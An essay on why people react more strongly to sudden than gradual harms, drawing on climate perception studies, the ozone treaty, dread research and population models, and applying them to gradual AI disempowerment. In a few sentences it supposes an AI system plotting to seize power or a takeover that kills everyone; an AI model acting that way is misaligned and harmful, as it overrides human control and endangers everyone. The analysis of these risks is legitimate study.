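The best evidence for Gilbert's claim about slowness comes from Twitter. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) examines how long a place has to be unusually warm or cold before people stop remarking on it. It analyses 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million people in the continental United States posted between March 2014 and November 2016.

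They used a list of words to identify tweets about the weather and checked 6,000 of the classifications by hand. For each county and week of the year, they compared the temperature with the average for that week in 1981–1990. They estimated how the number of weather tweets depended on the current temperature and on temperatures over the previous 15 years. Their model allowed for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, and lasting differences between counties.

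People tweeted more about cold weather when it was colder than usual for the place and season. But if a county had been about 3°C colder than its old average for more than five straight years, the cold no longer drew extra comment. People there seemed to compare the weather with what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four. Unusual heat lost its novelty even faster, though that estimate is less precise and covers only humid places.

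People may have stopped remarking on the weather because they had adapted, perhaps by buying warmer coats or air conditioners, and no longer suffered. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these tweets more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure.

Like Carla's reference point in the jar example, a baseline that moves this quickly can hide a large change. Moore and colleagues applied this moving baseline to 40 simulations of a high-emissions future, and 26% of years in this century seemed cooler than normal despite the steady warming.

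The study measures what people find worth mentioning, which is not the same as perceived severity. A person may stop tweeting about the heat because everyone already knows about it, and still consider it a disaster. The findings also cover only average temperatures. Moore and colleagues think storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to. They also say more work is needed to connect their measure to people's beliefs about climate change and support for policies.

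### Warnings about abrupt change

If slowness causes complacency, warnings about abrupt change should reduce it. Climate scientists can base such warnings on tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change sustains itself. The Amazon rainforest, for example, could pass one and turn into grassland.

In *Missing the (tipping) point*, Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 851 Norwegians. They randomly assigned 420 to read a text about tipping points and 431 to read one of similar length about climate change in general. Before and after reading, participants rated how much they agreed that climate change concerned them, from 1 ("completely agree") to 5 ("completely disagree").

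| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tipping points | 2.46 | 2.37 |
| Climate change in general | 2.54 | 2.54 |

The text about tipping points increased concern by about a tenth of a point. Nadeau and colleagues report a difference between the groups of 0.14 standard deviations (95% interval 0.00 to 0.27), but that figure is not adjusted for participants' concern before reading. The tipping-point group was already slightly more concerned, which accounts for nearly half of the final gap. After adjustment, the effect is about 0.08 standard deviations.

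An earlier German experiment, which Nadeau and colleagues discuss, found that climate change did not seem riskier overall when warming was presented as abrupt rather than gradual. Some of the 381 participants saw a text and an animated graph in which temperatures rose steadily, and others saw versions in which temperatures rose abruptly after a threshold. The abrupt versions made people think abrupt changes were more likely, but did not make climate change seem more catastrophic or less controllable. Participants also answered a version of the classic question about chronic and catastrophic risks, on a scale from 1 (chronic) to 7 (catastrophic). The average rating was 2.75, so people regarded climate change as a chronic risk whichever version they saw.

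The two experiments are compatible. With about 95 people per group, the German comparison has a margin of error of almost 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the Norwegian one. Together they suggest that a short text about abrupt change makes little difference. Longer and more vivid treatments might do more. Nadeau and colleagues cite a study in which people became more concerned after watching *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film about sudden cooling, but the film differs from a short text in many ways besides the speed of the disaster.

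Even a large effect would be hard to attribute to speed, because the Norwegian text also covered irreversibility and the possibility that one collapse triggers another. Irreversibility may matter more to people than speed does. When 153 participants tried to give an example of a tipping point, 46 mentioned that the change could not be undone, and only eight mentioned abruptness or acceleration.

Many tipping points are not sudden by human standards either. Coral reefs can collapse within years, but an ice sheet may take millennia. Mother Jones' *Why Describing Climate Shifts as "Tipping Points" May Backfire* quotes the objection that nobody will ever announce that today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing. Messages about tipping points may also have a drawback. Bellamy (2023), in *Public perceptions of climate tipping points*, surveyed 1,773 people in Britain and found them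 even more doubtful that humanity would respond effectively to tipping points than to climate change in general.

### Costs, free-riding and organised interests

Three other explanations of inaction would apply even if everyone understood the danger perfectly.

People have to pay for cutting emissions now, while most of the benefits come decades later. Weber describes evidence that people discount the near future especially steeply. Under one common formula, a benefit that arrives in *t* years is worth 1/(1 + *kt*) of its full value today. Suppose *k* is 0.25 and a measure that costs $100 brings a benefit worth $115 a year later. Today that benefit seems worth only $92, so a person with these preferences rejects the measure. But if she considers taking the same measure five years from now, the cost seems like about $44 and the benefit like $46, so she approves. When the five years are up,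 she rejects it again. Governments that set ambitious targets for later decades and postpone the cuts behave in much the same way.

Weber considers the formula mostly a restatement of the problem and prefers a psychological explanation: people imagine present sacrifices concretely and distant benefits abstractly. In an experiment by Dutt and Gonzalez, people who read a description of the consequences took more risks when the consequences came late rather than early, but this difference disappeared among people who learned about them from experience. In either case, the obstacle is delay rather than gradual change, so people would also discount a sudden catastrophe such as an asteroid that was certain to hit the Earth on a known day in 2090.

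Free-riding is a problem between countries. Suppose the world consists of 20 equal countries, and cutting a tonne of emissions costs $50 and prevents $200 of damage, or $10 per country. If every country cuts one tonne, each pays $50, avoids $200 of damage and is $150 better off. But a country that lets the other 19 make their cuts avoids $190 of damage and pays nothing. Each country therefore has a reason to hold back, even if its people understand and fear climate change. In 1997, the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones. A main concern was that other countries would gain at America's expense.

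A sudden climate catastrophe might be easier to prevent than a gradual one if governments knew exactly which level of emissions would trigger it, because one country's refusal to cut emissions could then bring disaster on everyone, including itself. Without that knowledge, each country can still hope that others will cut enough, so suddenness would not necessarily make prevention easier.

Organised interests are a problem within countries. A rule might cost 50,000 coal workers $20,000 each and save 100 million other people $20 each. It would save $2 billion in total and cost $1 billion, but only the workers would have enough at stake to march on the capital. Norway is a real example of divided interests. According to Nadeau and colleagues, it leads the world in the switch to electric cars, yet its government's policy is to develop the oil and gas industry rather than wind it down.

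Interested parties can also influence how people perceive a risk, which makes the explanations for low concern hard to separate. Weber reports that George W. Bush's administration told its departments to use the more neutral term "climate change" instead of "global warming". If the new wording made people less worried, a researcher who surveyed them might wrongly attribute their lack of alarm to the slowness of warming.

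### Is perception the bottleneck?

If the main obstacle were that people didn't see the danger, most would be unconcerned and unwilling to pay. That was more plausible in 2006 than it is now. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports that, of almost 130,000 people surveyed in 125 countries, 69% would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and 89% wanted their government to do more. Nadeau and colleagues also cite recent research showing that majorities in many countries no longer see climate change as a distant threat.

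The survey did find a misperception, but about other people rather than the climate. Respondents thought that only 43% of their compatriots would give 1% of their income. Sinclair et al. (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, call such misjudgments pluralistic ignorance and warn that they can create a "climate of silence". Someone who would contribute if others did may hold back because she underestimates how many others would. This is closer to the free-riding problem than to Weber's explanation.

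People can tell an interviewer that they would give up 1% of their income without having to do it, though, and studies that ask for real money are less encouraging. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) tested prominent messages on Americans, and none increased donations to environmental organisations. Several changed attitudes, but even the most effective moved beliefs by only a few percentage points, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*.

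Weber suggested simulating the concrete future consequences of warming to make it more alarming. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea with 1,654 American parents. Some read a factual climate report, while others read an AI-generated letter from the future, written as if by a stranger or by their own child. The letters increased parents' empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations. By contrast, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (2025) reports that people became more motivated to exert effort for the climate when the threat seemed immediate and local.

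The failure to increase donations has two plausible explanations. A person may be deeply worried and still see that her $20 will not change the climate, which would support the free-riding account. Or she may call herself worried without feeling much, which would support Weber, who always distinguished visceral fear from knowledge of the statistics. *Fear motivates and dread stalls* (2026) found that British people who happened to feel afraid during the study were more supportive of climate policies, while those who felt dread (the emotion, not the psychometric dimension) were not. The study can't show that fear caused the support.

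Ignorance of the danger therefore no longer seems to be the main obstacle, but shallow concern might still be an obstacle. Weber wrote that worry may be necessary but not sufficient for action. If so, the slowness of warming could have delayed the response in the early decades, while costs and interests account for more of the delay now.

### The ozone layer

Damage to the ozone layer also built up slowly, but governments agreed to stop it. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The gases stay in the atmosphere for decades, and the skin cancers they cause might appear decades after that. Yet the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFC production.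 Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

The treaty clearly shows that people can act on slow or delayed harms, but ozone depletion was easier to act on than climate change in several ways. In 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. The thinning soon became known as a "hole", a word that makes a matter of degree sound like something either present or absent, much like the frozen and unfrozen winters in Liu and colleagues' lake experiments. The loss had also developed in about a decade, quickly enough to shock the scientists who measured it, so it was not slow in every respect.

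The ozone hole can't fully explain why governments acted on ozone depletion, since the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans seven years before the hole was discovered. Scientists also had not firmly established the hole's cause when negotiators finished the Montreal Protocol.

Cheap substitutes probably mattered more. Spray cans worked well with other propellants, and manufacturers could develop new refrigerator coolants without the whole economy having to change. The benefits were so large compared with the costs that American government economists expected the treaty's cuts to pay off for the United States even if no other country made them. In the example with 20 countries, this is like lowering the cost of a cut from $50 to $5. Each country would then gain $10 from a cut that cost it $5, so it would no longer be better off free-riding.

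Rules on CFCs were easier to negotiate and enforce because a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's supply. The largest producer, DuPont, resisted regulation for years but began to support international limits in 1986, when it could hope to sell the replacements. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join. Fossil fuels have far more producers, and almost every industry uses them.

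We can't tell from one success which of these differences was decisive, but speed can't explain most of them. Making warming seem faster would not by itself have made oil less profitable or easier to replace.

### How far the precedent applies to AI

Governments can track global warming with a single, well-understood number. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven attention to climate tipping points*, put it at 1.34 to 1.41°C above the pre-industrial level as of 2024. No comparable number exists for human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Researchers can measure wages as a share of national income or count the decisions that officials leave to AI, but people may disagree about what these figures mean. A country could keep its wage share high while its elections decide less and less. Because a treaty needs something to measure, gradual disempowerment is harder to negotiate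 about than emissions.

Measuring temperature doesn't ensure that people pay attention to the most dangerous changes, however. Wang and colleagues examined 20,736 papers on parts of the climate system that could tip. Only 8.1% dealt directly with abruptness, irreversibility or related dynamics. Better measurements of AI's role in the economy might similarly show a steady trend without showing when people would lose the ability to reverse it.

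AI may change society much faster than carbon dioxide warms the planet, which could make the change easier to notice. Suppose wages fall from 60% to 40% of national income, and people compare each year with four years earlier, as Americans seem to do with the weather. If the fall takes 40 years, the share never seems more than two points below normal. If it takes four years, the share ends up 20 points below normal, which few people would overlook. The comparison with climate is therefore strongest for AI changes that take decades. At the speed of some recent changes in AI research, agreeing on a response in time would be harder than noticing the trend. However, nobody has measured how quickly people get used to AI, and they may adjust to it faster than they do to weather.

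Climate scientists also have a settled theory of what causes the harm, and almost all of them agree that human activity is warming the planet. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), with 10,527 participants, found that telling people about this agreement substantially corrected their estimates of it (by 0.47 standard deviations) but only slightly increased their belief in climate change. There is no such consensus about gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues' argument rests on plausible incentives, not on a tested model that predicts how much influence people lose for each task they hand over. Without such a model, companies can more easily argue that a given restriction would achieve nothing. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments don't need complete certainty to act, but its negotiators at least knew which gases to limit.

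AI looks more like the ozone case in that only a few companies develop the most capable models, so a treaty could begin with them. But the incentives of the firms that use AI look more like those of fossil-fuel users than those of spray-can makers. These firms have no cheap substitute for a system that does a job better and at lower cost than a person, and thousands of them would lose money by giving it up.

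Gilbert's point about the lack of a villain applies to some AI scenarios but not others. An AI system that plots to seize power has intentions, so it should hold people's attention much better than carbon dioxide does. Gradual disempowerment happens through managers and officials making choices that each look sensible, so, like climate change, it has no villain.

The most important difference between warming and gradual AI harms may be their effect on people's ability to respond. Warming can drain public budgets and cause conflict, but governments still depend on their citizens for taxes and labour. Gradual disempowerment would weaken that dependence. Epistemic erosion would make it harder for voters to recognise any problem, and on Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, earlier damage leaves society less able to withstand the next shock. Weber expected people to take warming seriously eventually,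 once they had experienced its consequences, though perhaps too late. With gradual disempowerment, people might come to take the problem seriously but no longer have the power to act on it.

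## When a stronger reaction to concentrated harm is justified

When public fears don't match death statistics, regulators have to decide whether a stronger reaction to some hazards is a mistake. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared the public's ranking of environmental problems with that of its experts. Sunstein (2001) reports in *The Laws of Fear* that radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents were among the public's five greatest health concerns, while the experts did not rank either. The public worried least about indoor air pollution and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, but the experts rated both as serious. The EPA noticed that its spending seemed to follow the public's ranking.

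If the experts were right, the money could have saved more lives elsewhere, but the spending might have been reasonable if the public was responding to something the experts had left out.

### Errors or values

Slovic thinks an expert who judges hazards only by counting deaths misses legitimate concerns. Suppose one hazard kills 100 skiers a year and another kills 100 people who live below a badly built dam. Such an expert would treat the two hazards as equal. But the skiers chose their risk, can reduce it by skiing more carefully and get all the enjoyment, while the people below the dam did not choose theirs, can do little about it and may not even use the electricity. Slovic calls the public's way of thinking a "rival rationality" that deserves respect.

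Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, accepts that such things can matter but doubts that Slovic's surveys show people weighing them. The respondents did not bring up control or fairness on their own, and their ratings on the researchers' scales may reflect fears they already had. The attributes on Slovic's list also don't easily explain some of the rankings. Of 90 hazards, smoking ranked ninth and marijuana 85th, although people choose to smoke both and neither kills many people at once. A simpler explanation is that people thought tobacco killed far more people.

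Sunstein argues that the public, like experts, mostly wants fewer deaths, but that it gets the facts wrong. People overestimate deaths from tornadoes and homicide, which come easily to mind, and underestimate deaths from strokes, asthma and diabetes. They may also see the risks of something without its benefits, or the benefits of a precaution without its drawbacks. In an example Sunstein takes from Howard Margolis, parents in New York demanded that schools remove their asbestos, which experts considered a small danger. When the work closed the schools for weeks, the parents turned against the removal.

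Sunstein suggests checking whether people who disagree with experts about a risk know roughly how many die from each hazard. Their values might explain the disagreement if they do, and their errors might explain it if they don't. Slovic's research includes evidence for both explanations. Sunstein cites its finding that people made large mistakes when estimating deaths from about forty causes. In *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk*, the philosopher Sabine Roeser cites its finding that laypeople came close to experts' estimates of annual deaths from activities and technologies but still judged the risks differently.

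In later work, which Roeser summarises, Sunstein also accuses people of "probability neglect", meaning that they focus on a frightening outcome and hardly care whether its chance is one in a thousand or one in a million. This could explain why someone worries more about an unlikely takeover than about a likely recession, but not why she would consider one of two equally likely catastrophes worse, since she would ignore probability for both.

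The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) recalls that Sunstein's remedy was to shift as much power over risk as possible to expert agencies insulated from politics. *Risk and Reason*, a review of one of his books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that he must show that the experts are right as well as that the public is wrong. Slovic found that toxicologists who worked for industry were far more optimistic about chemicals than those in government or universities, so training doesn't remove every bias. Sunstein acknowledges this but points out that toxicologists still disagree with the public much more than with one another.

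Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, replied that Sunstein treats people as bad calculators when their fears express a view of how society should be. They argue that people form beliefs about risk that fit and reinforce their worldview, a process they call cultural cognition. For example, someone who distrusts large companies might fear nuclear power partly because large companies run it. If so, leaving decisions about risk to cost-benefit experts would remove the public's values from the law as well as correct factual errors. Kahan and colleagues grant that removing those values might be the best argument for Sunstein's plan, because it would keep regulation from becoming a fight over whose way of life the state endorses.

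Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality (the ordinary limits of human thinking), not an alternative to it. People who know little about a danger adopt the beliefs of those around them, and like-minded groups become more extreme as they talk. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, argued that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing popular perceptions as products of bounded rationality.

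Both sides could be partly right, because a person may pick up a belief from friends that also expresses her values. But those values don't affect how likely a reactor is to melt down. Similarly, cultural cognition might explain why people disagree about whether a sudden or a gradual AI catastrophe would be worse, but it gives no reason to think that either would be worse.

In *Ethical intuitions about risks*, Roeser concedes that intuitions are a bad guide to the size of a risk but argues that they can be a legitimate guide to whether it is morally acceptable. Emotions such as compassion or indignation can draw attention to people who bear a risk while others profit from it, an imbalance that a sum of costs and benefits hides. She also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who stopped feeling emotions after a particular kind of brain damage. They did as well as before on intelligence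 tests and still knew that lying and stealing were wrong. But they behaved badly in real situations, and in a gambling experiment they took risks that other people found unacceptable.

These patients' cases suggest that people need emotions to make good decisions, but they don't show that any particular emotion is accurate. Roeser agrees that fear and disgust can mislead. One possible reason, given by Sunstein (2010) in *Moral Heuristics and Risk*, is that moral intuitions are simple rules that usually work but fail when people apply them outside their normal context. Human extinction is far outside that context. Psyche's *Emotions should be in the heart of complex political debates* recommends checking emotions against scientific information and imagining oneself in other people's positions. Hayenhjelm (2020), in *Are Moral Emotions Key to Informed Risk Decisions?*, asks whether emotions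 are what makes laypeople's participation valuable. Laypeople might instead contribute facts about their own lives that experts don't know.

Roeser argues that a single, sudden catastrophe can be morally worse than a chronic risk with the same expected harm. People can make roads safer year by year, but they may be unable to stop a nuclear meltdown once it starts. The argument depends on lost chances for correction, which a person can describe without feeling afraid. Fear may have first made her notice the problem, but once she has accounted for those lost chances, her fear isn't an additional reason to consider the catastrophe worse.

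### Counting the same feature twice

Slovic's and Roeser's arguments can justify adjusting a death count for features it leaves out, but not adjusting it again for dread. Suppose a planner starts with 1,000 expected deaths and raises the figure by 20%, to 1,200, because the victims can't control the hazard. She then raises it by another 50%, to 1,800, because people in a survey rated the hazard high on dread. But psychometric dread already combines ratings of uncontrollability, fatality and the power to kill many at once. The planner has therefore counted the lack of control twice, and to some extent the deaths as well.

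A premium for dread is easier to dispute when analysts name the features it covers. When the EPA analysed limits on arsenic, it tested the effect of valuing the risk 7% more highly because exposure was involuntary and uncontrollable. Critics can argue that 7% is too much or too little for those features, but they would find a general premium much harder to dispute because nobody could say which features it was meant to cover.

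Planners may also count probability twice if their severity score includes dread and they then multiply it by probability, because dread may already reflect probability. Sunstein points out that people dread cancer but not an attack by Martians, partly because the risk of cancer is not so low.

Dread ratings can still help a planner find something she has missed. If people dread one of two hazards much more and nothing in her estimate explains why, she should find out what they are responding to. Fear is also itself a harm, since people who live near a reactor might sleep badly for years even if it never has an accident. The estimate should include this harm once, but including it doesn't always make the sudden catastrophe look worse. People might feel much more anxiety during a thirty-year decline they can see happening than before an attack that comes without warning and kills everyone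 within hours.

### Do sudden deaths cost a population more?

Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013) offer another defense of the public's reaction in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*. They argue that killing many people at once does more damage than killing the same number over time, because fewer people are alive in the years that follow. A conference version is titled *Why 100 Once Is Worse Than 10 Times 10* (2013). Their argument also counts the children the victims would have had, whereas Galesic and Garcia-Retamero explained the fear of such events by the loss of a person's social circle.

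Bodemer and colleagues measure the damage in people-years, each one person alive for one year. Their first simulations used 160 people, spread evenly over ages 0 to 79. A sudden risk killed half of one age group immediately, while a continuous risk killed the same number in that age group over ten years. The researchers ran each of 24 scenarios 500 times, with growing, constant and shrinking populations. They then did the same with the US population of 2010, where the risks killed 20% of an age group.

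The sudden risk usually caused a greater loss of people-years than the continuous one. The difference was largest when children or young adults died, and it lasted throughout the simulated century. When older people died in the small population, the difference was smaller, shrank over time and sometimes reversed. In the US population, the sudden risk caused the greater loss whichever age group it affected. Bodemer and colleagues conclude that greater fear of sudden risks is not an irrational bias, though they acknowledge that a continuous risk might do more damage under other assumptions.

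However, the sudden and continuous risks always began at the same time, so all the victims of the sudden risk died at the beginning, while most victims of the continuous risk lived for several more years. A population of 1,000 that grows by 2% a year shows how much this matters.

| Deaths | Population after ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 1,219 |
| 100 at the start | 1,097 |
| 10 at the start of each year | 1,107 |
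| 100 at the start of the last year | 1,117 |

When the population is growing, an early sudden loss leaves fewer people than the gradual one and a late sudden loss leaves more, because growth compounds and each early death removes more descendants. If the 100 deaths come four and a half years in, the average date of the gradual deaths, the population ends at about 1,107, as it does after the gradual loss. If the population instead shrinks by 2% a year, the order reverses, with 735 people after the early loss, 727 after the gradual one and 719 after the late one.

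Timing also explains all the difference in an illustration that Bodemer and colleagues give before their simulations. Forty people are divided equally into four age groups. At each step, every young adult has one child and everyone moves up an age group. If a young adult dies, the population is one person smaller at that step and two smaller at every later step, because the child is missing too. Bodemer and colleagues calculated the first two rows of the next table, and the other two rows apply the same rules to a sudden event that happens later.

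| Deaths among young adults | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at step 1 | 35 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 185 |
| One at each of steps 1–5 | 39 | 37 | 35 | 33 | 31 | 30 | 205 |
| Five at step 3 | 40 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 205 |
| Five at step 5 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 225 |

If the sudden event happens at step 1, it removes 20 more people-years than the gradual deaths do. At step 3, midway through the gradual deaths, it removes the same number, and at step 5 it removes 20 fewer. The population ends at 30 in every row.

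The effect of age fits this explanation. A young victim who dies in the tenth year instead of the first has nine more years in which to have children. Elderly victims won't have more children in either case, and those who die in the first year lose about as many years of life as those who die in the tenth. Bodemer and colleagues add that pandemics and terrorist attacks are more likely than heart disease to kill the young. That could be a good reason to fear a pandemic more, but it depends on the victims' ages rather than on how quickly they die.

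A third set of simulations is harder to explain. It ignored age and started with 100 people, of whom the sudden risk killed 30%. The continuous risk was supposed to kill the same number over ten years. In a population with no growth, the sudden risk caused the loss of 355 more people-years over a century than the continuous risk did. Timing alone can't produce a gap that large. After the first year, the population with gradual deaths is larger by 27 people, then by 24, and so on down to zero, which adds up to 135 people-years. If each year's gradual deaths come at the end of the year, the total is 165, still less than half of 355.

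The rest of the gap can't come from concentration either. Without growth, each death removes one person from every later year, however many others die at the same time. One possible explanation lies in the published equations, which set each year's gradual deaths at a tenth of 30% of the current population. If the program recalculated this figure as the population shrank, the continuous risk killed only about 26 people instead of 30, and the four extra survivors added to the gap every year until the end of the simulation. With one event at a random date, this would produce a gap of roughly 290 people-years. But Bodemer and colleagues say the death tolls were equal, so the explanation may be different. For example, the simulation might have included several events per century.

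When a sudden and a gradual danger both begin today, the sudden one kills people earlier, as Bodemer and colleagues could reply. Dying earlier is worse, which is a reason to fear the sudden danger more. But that reason depends on when people die, so it would not justify extra fear of a sudden catastrophe forty years from now.

### An evolutionary theory of dread

McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’*, agree that evolution could have made people fear some causes of death more than others. But they object to measuring damage in people-years, because the result depends on how long one keeps counting and because natural selection acts on genes rather than on the size of a whole population. They instead model a gene that affects how people respond to danger and calculate how quickly its carriers multiply.

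Carriers of a gene might die in separate accidents, or a storm might kill many of them at once. Storms hurt the gene more, even if the average death rate is the same. Suppose there are 1,000 carriers and, for simplicity, no births. If accidents kill 30% of them in each of two periods, 700 remain after the first and 490 after the second. If a storm kills 60% in one period and nobody dies in the other, the average death rate is still 30%, but only 400 remain.

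In the full model, carriers pass on the gene at a rate *R* and die in accidents at a rate *A*. Storms strike at random, λ times a year on average, and each kills a proportion *p* of the carriers. The average death rate from storms is therefore *S* = λ*p*. Each storm multiplies the number of carriers by 1 − *p*, so McNamara and colleagues average the logarithm of that number, much as an investor would who wanted the best long-term growth. The gene's growth rate is then

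*R* − (*A* + *fS*), where *f* = −ln(1 − *p*)/*p*.

The inflation factor *f* is always greater than 1. It is about 1.05 if a storm kills 10% of carriers, 1.5 if it kills 60% and 2.6 if it kills 90%. A storm that comes every 20 years on average and kills 60% of carriers kills an average of 3% a year, but it slows the gene's spread as much as accidents that kill 4.6% a year.

McNamara and colleagues apply the model to a choice between driving and flying. Each car journey kills the driver with probability μ. A plane crashes with a lower probability λ, but a crash kills every carrier who flies that day. Suppose the gene makes each carrier fly with probability *q*. A small increase in *q* reduces road deaths in proportion to μ and increases the damage from crashes in proportion to λ/(1 − *q*). The gene spreads fastest when these two effects are equal, at *q* = 1 − λ/μ. If flying is ten times as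 safe as driving, 90% of carriers should fly and 10% should drive. Those who drive are in more danger, but they prevent a single crash from wiping out the gene.

The model assumes that one gene controls the response, that it has many carriers, that every storm kills the same proportion of them, and that plane crashes don't become more common when more people fly. It also requires disasters that kill a large share of the carriers. Such disasters are plausible if early humans lived in groups of relatives and seldom moved between them. People in today's hunter-gatherer societies do move between groups, though McNamara and colleagues point out that bad weather can hit neighbouring groups at the same time. Their argument is mathematical, and they offer no evidence that dread evolved this way.

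They also don't think it justifies people's fears today. They write that avoiding planes makes no evolutionary sense unless someone is travelling with a large share of her close relatives. And even a fear that helps genes spread may be a poor guide to what is good for people.

The theory gives even less reason to fear sudden catastrophes more than gradual ones with the same death toll, because it compares equal death *rates*. In the example with 1,000 carriers, the storm kills 600 people and the accidents kill 510, since the second round of accidents strikes a smaller group. An accident rate of 4.6% a year leaves 40% of the original carriers alive after 20 years, the same share as one storm. The inflation factor makes the survivors equal. If two catastrophes kill the same proportion of people, the factor gives no further reason to fear the sudden one more.

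### Thresholds

Concentration matters in itself when a group can recover from small losses but not from a large one. Imagine a village with enough land to feed 100 people. It needs at least 50 to bring in the harvest, and after a loss it can grow by up to six people a year, back up to 100. If six people die every year for ten years, the village replaces them each time and never has fewer than 94 inhabitants. If 60 die at once, only 40 remain, the harvest fails and the survivors have to leave. Both cases involve 60 deaths, and the sudden loss has the same effect whether it comes in the first year or the last.

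This depends on recovery as well as the threshold. If the village couldn't replace anyone, six deaths a year would take it below 50 in the ninth year. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis describes a similar process, in which each disruption leaves society weaker before the next one comes. People who gradually lose influence, and never regain any, could also end up with too little to reverse the trend.

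Thresholds sometimes make concentrated deaths less harmful than the same number spread out. Suppose there are ten such villages, and 510 people die within a short time. If 51 die in each village, all ten fall below 50 people and fail. If the deaths instead wipe out five villages and kill ten people in a sixth, the sixth and the four untouched villages survive as communities.

Thresholds can be a good reason to fear a sudden AI catastrophe more than a gradual one, if it leaves survivors. If a billion people died in a day, power stations, ports and hospitals would lose many of their staff at once, and more people would probably die as a result. If the same number died over 20 years, others could train to replace the workers who died. A comparison should include the further deaths in the sudden catastrophe's total loss *L*, but also giving that catastrophe extra weight would count them twice.

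### When both losses are total and permanent

Neither a sudden nor a gradual extinction leaves anyone to rebuild a population or keep a village going. A gene disappears when all its carriers die, whether in one storm or in separate accidents. If people survive but permanently lose all their influence, the population models don't measure that loss, because they only count deaths.

The date of the loss still matters, but a gradual catastrophe can come earlier than a sudden one. A takeover that kills people in 2060 takes fewer years of life from them than a decline that kills the same people between 2030 and 2060.

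The features that Slovic and Roeser emphasise don't consistently make either the sudden or the gradual path worse. A gradual loss might be less fair, for example, if the poorest people lost their income decades before anyone else. People might also have consented to some of its steps, which could make it more acceptable or just more regrettable.

These arguments therefore give no reason to rank the sudden catastrophe as worse if both paths end in the same total and permanent loss, with the same number of years lost. Roeser's point about the meltdown that nobody can stop still holds, but it concerns how likely a loss is to become total, not how bad a total loss would be.

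## Suddenness, irreversibility and chances for correction

If a sudden and a gradual catastrophe cause the same permanent loss, their speed is no further reason to call one worse. But people facing a danger rarely know in advance whether its losses will be permanent. If the sudden hazards people dread usually turned out to be irreversible, dread would be a useful warning sign of permanent loss, even though it isn't a measure of permanence.

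### Is dread a good sign of irreversibility?

Three of the rating scales in Slovic's longer list from the 1980s come close to irreversibility: whether a risk is uncontrollable, whether it is hard to reduce, and whether it threatens future generations. All three belong to the dread factor, but none of them covers whether people could undo the harm.

Passengers can't control a falling plane, but investigators can find the fault and airlines can fix it in the rest of the fleet. Nobody can reduce the risk of an earthquake, but people can rebuild a city after one. CFCs threatened future generations, but the ozone layer is recovering.

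Suddenness is also an unreliable sign of irreversibility. Cities usually recover from earthquakes, which are sudden, while a species that slowly loses its habitat may be permanently lost. An AI takeover that killed everyone would be irreversible and score high on dread, so dread would correctly indicate irreversibility. It would probably fail to do so for the relative version of gradual disempowerment, which might be permanent without killing anyone.

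The meaning of "irreversible" is also unclear. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a narrow sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon can never spend the same afternoon working. Environmentalists who worry about irreversible harm mean large and lasting changes for the worse, and even these vary in how reversible they are. People can restore some damaged places cheaply, others only at enormous cost, and some not at all.

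Irreversibility also matters little unless the harm is serious. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, for example, but people don't think wisdom teeth need special protection. On this view, permanence makes a serious harm worse, whether the harm happens in a day or over a century.

### The value of keeping an option open

Economists have a more precise reason for caution about irreversible choices, which goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In Sunstein's account, they imagined officials who must decide, before anyone knows how much a redwood forest is worth, whether to preserve it or open it to logging.

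This invented example has the same structure as one in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*. Logging a forest earns $50 million in each of two periods. A standing forest is worth $20 million in the first period. In the second period, it is worth $120 million if one of its plants yields a valuable drug and $10 million if none does. The two outcomes are equally likely, and researchers will know which is true by the start of the second period. The table shows the expected value of each plan in millions of dollars.

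| Plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log now | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Preserve for good | 20 | 65 | 85 |
| Wait, then choose | 20 | 85 | 105 |

An official who compares only the first two plans will log the forest. Waiting is better than either, because she can preserve the forest if the drug exists (worth $120 million) and log it if not (worth $50 million), for an average of $85 million. The chance to decide after learning whether the drug exists adds $20 million to the value of leaving the forest standing. This $20 million is the option value, which Arrow and Fisher originally called quasi-option value.

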